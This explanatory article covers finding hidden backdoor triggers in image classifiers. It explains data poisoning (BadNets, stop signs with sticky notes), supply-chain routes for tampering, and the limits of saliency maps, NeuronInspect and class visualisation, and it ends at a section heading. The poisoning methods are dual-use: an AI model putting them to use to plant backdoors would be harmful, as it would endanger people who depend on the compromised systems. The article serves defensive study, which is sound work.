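# Finding hidden backdoor triggers in image classifiers by visualising what each class responds to

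## What a backdoor is and what an inspector has to work with

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a handful of traffic signs. Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using labelled examples. A backdoor, or Trojan, is an association that an attacker plants in the network between a pattern, called the trigger, and a class the attacker chooses, called the target class. The network classifies ordinary pictures normally, but when a picture contains the trigger, it outputs the target class instead of the right one.

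Someone who receives a finished network and suspects a backdoor will have difficulty finding the trigger, because it could be almost any pattern and is probably absent from every picture they have. One family of methods tries to recover the trigger from the network itself. The inspector uses the weights, alone or with a few ordinary images, to synthesise a picture of what each class responds to, then looks for anything that does not belong.

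### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 784 brightness values, and a colour image has three values per pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer gives one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If a sign classifier gives logits of 5 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning", the probability of "stop" is about 94 per cent, and the network outputs "stop" because it has the highest score.

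The logit is better than the probability for studying one class at a time. The probability of "stop" can rise just because the other two logits fell, even if the picture looks no more like a stop sign than before. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early work on visualising what a network has learned, used the logit for this reason.

Anyone who has the weights can also work out how a logit would respond to changes in the pixels. The gradient of a logit S at a picture x is a list g with one number for each pixel value, and for a small change d to the picture

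S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + g · d

where the last term multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient and adds up the products. If a pixel has a gradient of 2, brightening it by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. If its gradient is near zero, a small change there does almost nothing. As Simonyan and colleagues put it, the largest gradients mark the pixels that need to change least in order to move the score most. (Their sizes, drawn as an image, make a simple saliency map.) The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network, with the same machinery that training uses. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights; here the weights stay fixed and the pixels are the variable.

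The approximation is good only close to x, and pasting a sticker onto a picture is a large change, so one gradient cannot predict its effect. But an inspector can take a small step in the direction of the gradient, recompute the gradient at the new picture, and repeat this for hundreds of steps. Most methods for synthesising triggers build on this loop.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

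The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training set. An early web page of a US government research programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, gives the example of a network learning to tell traffic signs apart. The attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". If the network later steers a car, the attacker can make the car run a stop sign by putting a sticky note on the sign.

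The network learns both lessons because training penalises errors on all the examples together. Thousands of plain stop signs pull the weights towards "stop", while the doctored ones pull them towards "speed limit". Weights that respond to the yellow square fit both sets of examples, and a large network has ample room for them. The attacker has to choose how many examples to doctor, and *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of trigger size, position and colour, describes the trade-off. Poisoning a small share of the pictures makes the backdoor harder to embed but leaves the ordinary task almost untouched, while poisoning a large share strengthens the backdoor but may damage the ordinary task. The attacks compared in *SoK* poisoned from half a per cent to half of the training data.

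Research on backdoors in image classifiers goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which began with a standard network that read 99.5 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, the researchers trained a network to read the first digit as the second whenever the pixel was bright. On clean images, meaning those without the trigger, these networks had an error rate at most 0.17 percentage points above the standard network's, and in some cases lower. On images with the trigger, they failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09 per cent of the time.

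Gu and colleagues then backdoored a detector, a network that both locates and classifies objects, using photographs of US traffic signs. They used three triggers the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each backdoored network misclassified over 90 per cent of the stop signs bearing its trigger as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, which the network labelled a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

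Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0 per cent for the detector without a backdoor and 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent for the three backdoored ones. However, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent in the detector with the bomb trigger. A buyer might have noticed this drop by comparing the detector with one trained without a backdoor, but few buyers have one. Even then, the buyer would have learned only that the detector was weak on speed-limit signs, not that a picture of a bomb was the trigger.

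### Why a clean test set cannot expose it

Buyers normally check a classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures that were not used in training. If none of these pictures contains the trigger, the backdoor is never activated and does not affect the measured accuracy. Adding more clean pictures would give a more precise accuracy figure for the ordinary task but no information about the backdoor. The tester would need to add pictures containing the trigger, but does not know what the trigger is.

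The trigger is also unlikely to turn up by chance. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* programme page, the attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal operation, because a common one would cause visible failures and make users suspicious. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, contrasts backdoors with "availability" poisoning, which degrades a model on all its inputs. Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics, but a backdoor affects a small set of inputs that the attacker picks.

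Measuring a backdoor therefore requires a second figure besides clean accuracy, the attack success rate. This is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. It excludes images already in the target class because the model would put them there anyway. The yellow square's attack success rate on stop signs was 90.3 per cent. A universal trigger works on images of all classes, while other triggers work only on particular source classes. The MNIST pairs are of this second kind, with the first digit giving the source class and the second the target.

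An inspector with some clean images can calculate the same rate for any candidate pattern that a search finds. A high rate proves that the pattern works as a trigger, but not that anyone planted it.

### Why anyone inspects a finished model

An organisation that collected its own data and trained its own network could look for the poison in the data. Many organisations cannot do this, and that was the premise of the TrojAI programme. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020 to build tools that detect backdoors in a completed model before anyone deploys it. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain the focus on completed models by how organisations get them. Organisations buy models from vendors, download them from open repositories, or retrain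 part of an existing model for a new task. In all these cases they see little or nothing of the original training data.

An attacker can plant a backdoor at several points in the supply chain. Large datasets are often lists of files hosted on many separate web domains, and Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired domain and serve altered pictures to everyone who still trusts the address. They also describe how security researchers gained access to private models on commercial AI platforms through misconfigured systems, and how insiders could tamper with models using their own credentials. An attacker with access to the weights can edit the network directly, without changing the training data. An inspector who examines the finished model does not need to know which of these routes the attacker took.

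Retraining a downloaded model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than a counterpart without the backdoor, but 61.6 per cent when the original trigger was present. They also found that 22 entries in the most popular model repository in 2017 had no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a download. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch.

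Some researchers think the field relies too heavily on defences applied after training. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60 per cent of the defences start from an already trained model. They object that the attack has succeeded by then, and that defences before and during training can be more effective. This is a good objection for an organisation that trains its own models, but someone who downloads a model can only act after training.

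Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and that scans of public model repositories with the TrojAI programme's own detectors found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Those detectors can miss backdoors, so the scans don't rule out such attacks. Because of the lack of observed attacks, the evidence on inspection methods comes overwhelmingly from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. TrojAI's evaluators alone built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and roughly 6,800 of the total were image classifiers.

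### What the inspector holds and what is missing

The inspector has the network's weights and can compute the logits and gradients for any image, but doesn't know the trigger or the target class. The attacker kept the poisoned images, and there is usually no copy of the network without the backdoor to compare against.

A backdoor is fairly easy to locate inside a network when the trigger is known. In their traffic-sign detectors, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons, the network's individual computing units, that became active only when the trigger was present. They found them by averaging the network's internal activity over clean pictures and over triggered pictures, then subtracting one average from the other. An inspector who doesn't have the trigger can compute only the clean average, so can't make this comparison. Looking at the weights directly was less helpful. A backdoored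 MNIST network had visible filters in its first layer devoted to the trigger, but Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks.

Studies differ in which clean images they assume an inspector has, and this determines which methods the inspector can run. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which set the pattern for much of the later research, gives the inspector the trained network and a set of correctly labelled samples. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) assumes that the training set is unavailable but that the inspector can collect a small clean set covering every class. This is often realistic, since anyone can photograph a few traffic signs, but less so for medical scans or a model with thousands of classes. For object detectors, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction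 Distribution Shift* (2026) also gives the inspector statistics on how often each class occurred in training. It justifies this by noting that TrojAI supplies them along with example images.

At the strict end, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) allows no images. Its inspector feeds inputs to the network's final part and reads the logits, without access to that part's weights or gradients. An inspector who has the weights but no images can do more, because the gradient loop can start from a blank or random picture. However, this inspector cannot test whether a candidate trigger works on real pictures of other classes, and so cannot measure the attack success rate.

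### Four questions to keep apart

"Did the inspection find the backdoor?" can mean four things, and a method may do well on one and badly on the next.

Some methods detect whether a model is backdoored without producing any picture. One of the two main approaches in TrojAI, for example, looked for statistical anomalies in the weights. A correct detection is enough to reject a model if the buyer can get another. Wang and colleagues point out that getting another is often difficult, for instance when the task is unusual or the original training data are gone.

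*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* treats identifying the target class as a separate question from whether the model is backdoored. *Neural Cleanse* answers both questions together, because it searches for a trigger for every class in turn and reports a backdoor when one class stands out from the rest.

An inspector who wants to know what the trigger looks like may find a pattern that works but isn't the one the attacker used. Wang and colleagues search for the smallest change that sends pictures to the target class, and they warn that the result may be smaller than the planted trigger or look different from it. The network may have learned to respond to only one corner of a sticker, in which case the search returns just that corner.

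A synthesised picture is more useful to an inspector if a person can name what it shows. Someone who recognises a yellow sticky note can search the training photographs for sticky notes, if the photographs still exist, or put one on a real sign and see what the network does. A patch of coloured speckle may flip every test image to the target class without giving the inspector a recognisable object to look for.

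## Why a saliency map misses a trigger that is not in the image

A saliency map shows how much each part of a given image matters to the network's score for a class. An inspector who has a network and some clean images will probably try this first. The inspector could draw a map for every class on a few hundred clean images and look for something odd, such as a "speed limit" map that highlights an empty patch of a stop sign. The simple argument that this cannot work, because clean images do not contain the trigger, is nearly right.

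### Four kinds of saliency map

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient from the previous section, with each pixel's brightness showing the size of the logit's gradient there. It measures sensitivity to small changes, so a pixel that is black in the image can be bright on the map if lightening it slightly would change the logit.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. A black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero however large its gradient is. These products come closer than the gradient alone to showing how much each pixel contributes to the logit. If the logit is just a weighted sum of the pixels, the products add up exactly to the logit.

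Integrated gradients does the same for functions that are not straight lines. It starts from a baseline image b, usually all black, and fades it step by step into the actual image x. Pixel i gets its average gradient along the way, multiplied by its total change:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The entries add up to S(x) − S(b), the difference in score between the image and the baseline.

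Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Many image classifiers slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last layer of these filters, weights each one by the gradient of the logit with respect to it, and adds them up to make a heatmap. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) describes Grad-CAM as highlighting large regions that matter to the prediction. A filter that doesn't respond to anything in the image doesn't contribute to the heatmap.

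### The argument and a four-pixel example

The argument against using these maps to find an unknown trigger has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A saliency map divides the credit for a class score among the parts of the given image.
2. A clean image does not contain the trigger.
3. So a saliency map of a clean image cannot depict the trigger.

A classifier with only four pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows how this plays out. Pixels n1 and n2 carry normal features of the target class, and pixels t1 and t2 carry the trigger. The target logit is

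S = n1 + n2 + 10 · ReLU(t1 + t2 − 1.5)

ReLU, a common non-linear function in network layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last term is the backdoor. It adds nothing until t1 + t2 exceeds 1.5, then rises steeply.

In the clean image (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3), with the pixels in the order n1, n2, t1, t2, the trigger pixels add up to 0.7, so the last term is zero and the logit is 0.5. A slight change to t1 or t2 still leaves their sum far below 1.5, so both have a gradient of zero. If the attacker sets t1 and t2 to 1, the last term becomes 10 × 0.5 = 5, the logit rises to 5.5, and both trigger pixels have a gradient of 10.

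| Map | Clean image | Same image with t1 = t2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 10, 10) |
| Gradient times input | (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 10, 10) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 2.5, 2.5) |

All three maps clearly highlight the trigger when it is present and leave it blank when it is absent. They differ only in how much they attribute to it. As the image fades in from black, the sum of the trigger pixels passes 1.5 three quarters of the way along. Integrated gradients therefore counts the gradient of 10 only over the last quarter of the path and gives each trigger pixel 2.5. The four entries then add up to 5.5, as they should. Gradient times input gives a total of 20.5 because it applies the gradient at the end of the path to the whole path.

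Grad-CAM would also miss the trigger. If we treat the ReLU unit as a filter, the logit's gradient with respect to its output is 10 on every image. But Grad-CAM multiplies that gradient by the output, which is zero on the clean image, so the unit adds nothing to the map.

Saliency maps also miss a trigger when only part of it is in the image. With t1 = 1 and t2 = 0.3, the sum is 1.3, and every map still gives the trigger pixels zero. Real backdoors can behave like this. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes attacks in which a network assigns people to the target class when they wear a hat and a bow tie together, but classifies them correctly when they wear only one of the two. An inspector could have many photographs of people wearing one or the other and never set off the backdoor.

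### Where the argument has a gap

The first premise does not quite hold for the input gradient. This map measures how a small change to the image would affect the classifier's output, and such a change can add something not already there.

If the four-pixel model had no ReLU, its last term would be 10 · (t1 + t2 − 1.5) and the whole model would be linear. Its input gradient would then be (1, 1, 10, 10) on every image, so the inspector could read the trigger's weights from any clean picture. The single bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used on handwritten digits could work this way. That corner is always dark in the original images, so even a linear classifier could give it a huge weight without losing accuracy on clean digits. The gradient would then be large at the corner on every digit, but gradient times input would still be zero there because the pixel's value is zero.

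So for the input gradient, the argument also requires that the part of the network that detects the trigger is off on clean images and stays off when the pixels change slightly. The ReLU makes this true in the four-pixel model, but it may or may not be true in a real network.

There is some reason to expect a trigger detector to stay off on clean images. A detector that is partly on affects the scores of clean images, and training on those images penalises this if it causes mistakes. In the linear version of the model, changing t1 by 0.1 moves the target logit by a full point, so ordinary variation in those pixels would distort the scores of clean images. Gu and colleagues also found neurons in their traffic-sign networks that respond only to the trigger, which fits this expectation. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports a similar switch in vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list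 of features for other models to use. Nearly all of the encoder's attention goes to an active trigger when the picture contains one, and it returns to the ordinary features once the trigger is disrupted enough to stop working.

Some saliency methods also use images close to the given one. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and the noise could in principle switch the detector on. A typical setting is 50 copies, with noise whose standard deviation is 15 per cent of the pixel range. In the four-pixel model, noise of that size pushes t1 + t2 from 0.7 to above 1.5 in only about one in 12,000 copies.

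Changing the baseline in integrated gradients can also make a clean image's map mark the trigger pixels. With a white baseline instead of a black one, the fade begins at (1, 1, 1, 1), where the backdoor is active, and the map gives t1 and t2 about −2.3 and −2.7. This works only because a white image happens to contain the trigger. If the trigger were a yellow square or a picture of a flower, the inspector would need a baseline that contained it.

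### Tests on models with a known shortcut

The most direct test of saliency maps on images without the crucial pattern comes from research on spurious signals, which are accidental cues that a network learns to rely on, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each training set, they added a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the images of one class as the spurious signal.

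They then checked that the networks used the signal. They took images that a network did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured the share that the network moved into that class, which is the same measure as the attack success rate. They called a network spurious if the figure was above 85 per cent, and normal if it was below 10 per cent for every signal and every class. Unlike in a backdoor, the tagged images had their correct labels, so they also contained genuine evidence for the class. In both cases, though, an inspector has to find a pattern that controls the output but is missing from the available images.

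Adebayo and colleagues used three measures, each a comparison of two saliency maps:

- With the signal in the image, how similar is a spurious network's map to an ideal map that marks only the signal? A high value means the method finds a signal that the user already has in the picture.
- With the signal absent, how similar are the maps of a spurious and a normal network? A high value means that nothing in the map would alert an inspector.
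- With the signal in the image, how similar are the maps of a normal and a spurious network? A high value means the method tends to raise false alarms about networks that ignore the signal.

They measured similarity with SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high, while two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. For the tag, the first two measures came out as follows. (Guided Backprop is a version of the input gradient that discards negative values on their way back through the network.)

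| Method | Tag present, similarity to ideal map: hands | knees | dogs | Tag absent, similarity of spurious and normal: hands | knees | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

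When the tag was in the image, all four methods marked it at least roughly, and Guided Backprop did best. But Guided Backprop also produced much the same map for a network that depended on the tag and one that did not when the tag was absent. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that maps from this type of method barely depend on the weights in a network's upper layers, which would explain why the maps are crisp and why they were so similar for the two networks.

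The false alarms weaken even the results in the left half of the table. On tagged dog photographs, the normal networks' gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map, which marks only the tag, while the spurious networks' maps scored 0.71. So the gradient marked the tag at least as clearly for networks that ignored it as for networks that relied on it. When the image contained blur instead, no method's maps scored above 0.35 against the ideal map.

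Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a saliency map can confirm reliance on a visible signal if the user already suspects it. The user has to supply an image that contains the signal and draw the map for the class the signal is tied to. An inspector looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger or the target class.

### Whether a difference between maps would alert anyone

In the right half of the table, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. These scores could also mean that the maps of a spurious and a normal network look different enough for an inspector to notice.

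However, two normal networks also produce different maps if they start training from different random weights, so a similarity of 0.35 is a warning only if the maps from normal networks are much more similar than that. The inspector would also need a normal network to compare against, and usually has none.

Adebayo and colleagues tested the question on people too. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names, or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups that the classifier might rely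 on a spurious signal. The median answers were:

| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad maps lowered people's median rating of the spurious model by one point compared with the control group. That left the rating at the middle of the scale, and adding a warning didn't lower it further. The only group to rate the spurious model negatively had both a warning and TCAV, a tool that requires someone to name the suspected feature first. Small differences between these medians don't mean much, since the control group that received a warning preferred the spurious model to the normal one.

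Denain and Steinhardt made the missing comparison between normal networks, and they used real backdoors. They trained 12 normal networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also trained six networks with backdoors, and these lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. For each of 50 ordinary photographs, they scored a network by measuring the distance between its saliency maps and those of the 12 normal networks, then dividing by the typical distance among the normal networks. They counted a saliency method as detecting a backdoored network if the network's average score was higher than that of every normal network.

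Integrated gradients detected one of the six, Grad-CAM three and Guided Backprop four. By this rule, a thirteenth normal network would rank first by luck about one time in 13, so one detection is very little evidence and four is a real but unreliable signal. The same methods did much better at identifying which images set off the abnormal behaviour, scoring 94 to 100 per cent where guessing gives 50. The two tasks differ in that the second includes pictures with the trigger in them.

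A fifth method, the caricature, did detect all six backdoored networks from the ordinary photographs. A caricature is an image synthesised to excite one of a network's layers in the same way as a given photograph. Like the saliency methods, the method needed the 12 normal networks as a reference, and the researchers could not tell from a high score what the trigger was.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied to Adebayo and colleagues the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), objecting that the similarity figures are very hard to interpret. To show this, they created ideal saliency maps for a toy task, along with maps of pure noise. With the signal absent, the similarity between spurious and normal networks was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. Because the measure could not separate a perfect method from a useless one, it is a poor basis for saying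 that a method fails.

As an alternative, the researchers trained a second network to classify saliency maps by whether they came from a spurious model or a normal one. For each of three signals (a square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the second network on maps from 140 of these 200 models and tested it on maps from the other 60. Random guessing would be right half the time.

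The maps were made with integrated gradients, and they contained a good deal of information even when the signal was absent. On dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes, the second network was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time for images of the class tied to the signal, and 59 to 69 per cent of the time for images of other classes. On 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered three-dimensional scenes, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time for both groups of images. Cardozo and colleagues add that the 3dshapes maps show no obvious sign that a person could use.

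This corrects the claim that maps of clean images are uninformative. Learning a shortcut can change how a network handles everything else. For example, a network that can use a corner square can rely less on shape, and its maps may show that reduced reliance without showing the square. The effect is probably weaker for a backdoor, since the network must still use the ordinary features to classify clean images. A bigger obstacle is that the second network was trained on 70 spurious models, all with the same signal as the test models. An inspector would already have to know the trigger to build such a tool for a suspect classifier.

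### Maps of images that do contain the trigger

This limitation might matter less if an inspector had a triggered image, for instance from the logs of a system that had misbehaved. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested saliency methods on such images in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted backdoors in two ImageNet classifiers, using small pictures as triggers that each covered about a twelfth of the photograph (a later section describes the full set). They took 100 photographs with a trigger pasted in, drew saliency maps with 16 methods, and measured how well each map correlated, pixel by pixel, with the trigger's true position.

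The baseline for the saliency methods was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image after another and records how far the score falls, beat it consistently. Five other methods, including the input gradient, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including integrated gradients, did not.

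Occlusion may do well because it measures the effect of a large change, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny one. In the four-pixel model, blacking out t1 in the triggered image switches off the backdoor and cuts the logit from 5.5 to 0.5. Blacking it out in the clean image changes nothing. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly for very small features, very large ones, and sets of features.

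Denain and Steinhardt interpret this result more favourably: most methods could roughly locate the trigger but could not beat a simple baseline. Both interpretations can be true. An edge detector will mark a picture of a fish pasted into a landscape because the picture has plenty of edges, but it will also mark the horizon and the trees. A saliency map that does the same includes the trigger without singling it out. This fits the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, where the maps marked a tag whether or not the network used it.

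The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes two defences that use saliency on triggered images and add a step to make up for this weakness. SentiNet finds the most salient region of an incoming image, pastes it onto other images, and checks whether they change class too. This tests directly whether the region works as a trigger, so the saliency map is only needed to suggest candidates. Februus cuts out the suspect region and fills the hole with plausible background before the network classifies the image. Both defences protect a system in use, but they need an image that contains the trigger, so they can only act once an attack is under way.

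### Flagging the target class from clean images

Saliency maps might help an inspector find a backdoor without showing the trigger. If the trigger detector is slightly active on clean images, the target class's maps might differ statistically from those of the other classes, even if no single map looks strange. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) uses this idea to detect backdoors, and is the strongest argument for using saliency on clean images.

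The method computes a saliency map for each class on each of a set of clean images, using the gradient of the class's logit and keeping only positive contributions. It then computes three numbers for each class. The first is the total brightness of the map, on the assumption that the target class's map will light up only where the trigger would go. The second measures how abruptly brightness varies between neighbouring pixels, since triggers tend to be compact. The third measures how much the maps change between images, since an ordinary class's map should move with the object, while a fixed trigger stays in the same place.

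The method computes a weighted sum of the three numbers for each class and looks for a class whose sum is unusually low. It takes the distance between each class's sum and the median sum, then divides it by the median of all such distances. A class is treated as a suspect if its sum is below the median and this ratio is above 2.

Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect on traffic signs with 43 classes, using 20 combinations of trigger pattern, position and size. It flagged only the target class in all 20, with ratios from 3.04 to 4.03. The highest ratio in a network without a backdoor was 1.34. In the same tests, Neural Cleanse, the trigger search by Wang and colleagues, flagged only the target class in 11 cases. It flagged the target and one other class in two, only other classes in two, and nothing in five, mostly those with the largest triggers. NeuronInspect took 54 seconds, against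 557 for Neural Cleanse. It also detected a faint pattern spread over the whole image, but only narrowly, with a ratio of 2.24.

These results show that the extra premise can be false. At least in these networks, the gradients on clean images carried some trace of the backdoor. The four-pixel model would show no such trace, because the gradient with respect to the trigger pixels is exactly zero on clean images.

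However, the evidence is narrow. The method's own designers tested it on small images of digits and traffic signs, with one target class in each dataset. The digit network without a backdoor had a ratio of 1.77, not far below the threshold of 2. Detection also depends on choices that an inspector would have to get right in advance. The weights on the three numbers differed between the digits and the signs. Huang and colleagues flagged two innocent classes along with the target when they used only the third number, and they missed the target when they used either of the other two alone. They could not detect the backdoor at all when they replaced their way of comparing maps between images with SSIM, the index that Adebayo and colleagues used.

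NeuronInspect also identifies only the suspect class, not the trigger. The paper presents this as an advantage because the method avoids the work of reconstructing the trigger. But an inspector who learns that "speed limit" is suspect still can't tell whether to look for a yellow square or a flower, and has no pattern to paste onto a stop sign to test the suspicion. Even if the averaged maps were brighter in one corner, they would suggest only where the trigger goes, not its colour or shape.

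Like Huang and colleagues, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* assumes that the inspector has no triggered images. It treats detecting a compromised network and identifying its trigger as separate tasks, and tackles identification first because a method that can find the trigger leads to a simple way of detecting a compromised network.

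## Synthesising the image a class responds to most

Class visualisation searches for the image that would give a class its highest score. Unlike a saliency map, it doesn't need an existing image to explain. If a trigger raises the class's score, it may appear in the result even if the inspector has never had an image containing it. The usual technique is activation maximisation, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to ImageNet classifiers in 2013, crediting 2009 work by Erhan and others.

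### The search, step by step

The search looks for the image x that solves

max over x of f_c(x) − λR(x)

Here f_c(x) is the logit of class c, which the previous sections called S. R is a regulariser, a penalty that steers the search away from pictures of an unwanted kind, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A typical run goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Shift, rotate and rescale it slightly, by random amounts.
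3. Run the altered image through the network and compute the gradient of f_c − λR with respect to the original pixels.
4. Move every pixel a small step along the gradient.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 rounds. In each round, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

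Simonyan and colleagues had used a simpler version, which started from an image of zeros and used the sum of the squared pixel values as the regulariser. They had subtracted the average training image from all the network's inputs, so zero represented that average rather than black.

For a linear classifier f_c(x) = w · x, the gradient of the whole objective is w − 2λx, which is zero when x = w/(2λ). The visualisation is then the weights drawn as a picture, and λ sets the contrast. Without the regulariser, the pixel values would grow without limit.

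### Why the logit and not the probability

The first section gave the main reason for using the logit, which is that a class's probability can rise just because the other logits fall. The gradient of the probability P_c contains this effect as a separate term:

∇P_c = P_c × (∇f_c − Σ_j P_j ∇f_j)

The sum runs over all the classes, and subtracting it steers the search towards pictures that lower the scores of the other likely classes. The search can stall at the start because, with 1,000 classes, P_c is around 0.001 and the steps are tiny. It can also stall once P_c is close to 1, because the sum is then nearly equal to ∇f_c and the bracket shrinks to almost nothing.

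Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and got less distinct pictures. Olah and colleagues found the same but are less sure why. It may be harder to optimise through the softmax function, and they note that maximising the probability works well when a strong regulariser keeps the pictures realistic.

Maximising a class's logit can fail to reveal a backdoor trigger. A trigger can make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by raising the "speed limit" logit, lowering the "stop" logit, or both. If it mostly lowers the "stop" logit, an image that maximises the "speed limit" logit is unlikely to contain the trigger.

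### Getting rid of the speckle

Without a regulariser, the search usually produces noise that the network responds to strongly. Olah and colleagues relate this noise to adversarial examples, which are ordinary pictures with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. They don't fully understand the cause, but the noise seems to come partly from layers that skip pixels or merge neighbouring ones. These layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradients that pass back through them.

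One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The total variation penalty, for instance, adds up the differences in brightness between neighbours. It also discourages genuine edges, and it penalises tiny triggers especially heavily for their size. A single bright pixel on a black background has four edges. A bright square of 10 by 10 pixels has 40 edges for its 100 pixels, so the penalty per bright pixel is a tenth as large. The penalty therefore removes details like the one-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues planted in their digit classifiers.

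The random shifts and rotations suppress speckle, which usually loses its effect when it moves by a pixel or two. Only patterns that still work after small movements keep growing. These would include a yellow square that works anywhere on a sign, but might not include a trigger that works only in one exact position.

The strongest regularisers use a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures from a short list of numbers. The search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. *Fill in the blanks* (2024) describes a general shift towards this approach as generative models improved. Generators give the most photographic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network under inspection and what from the generator. A generator trained only on normal traffic signs may also be unable to produce one with a bomb on it.

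### Pixels, waves and pattern networks

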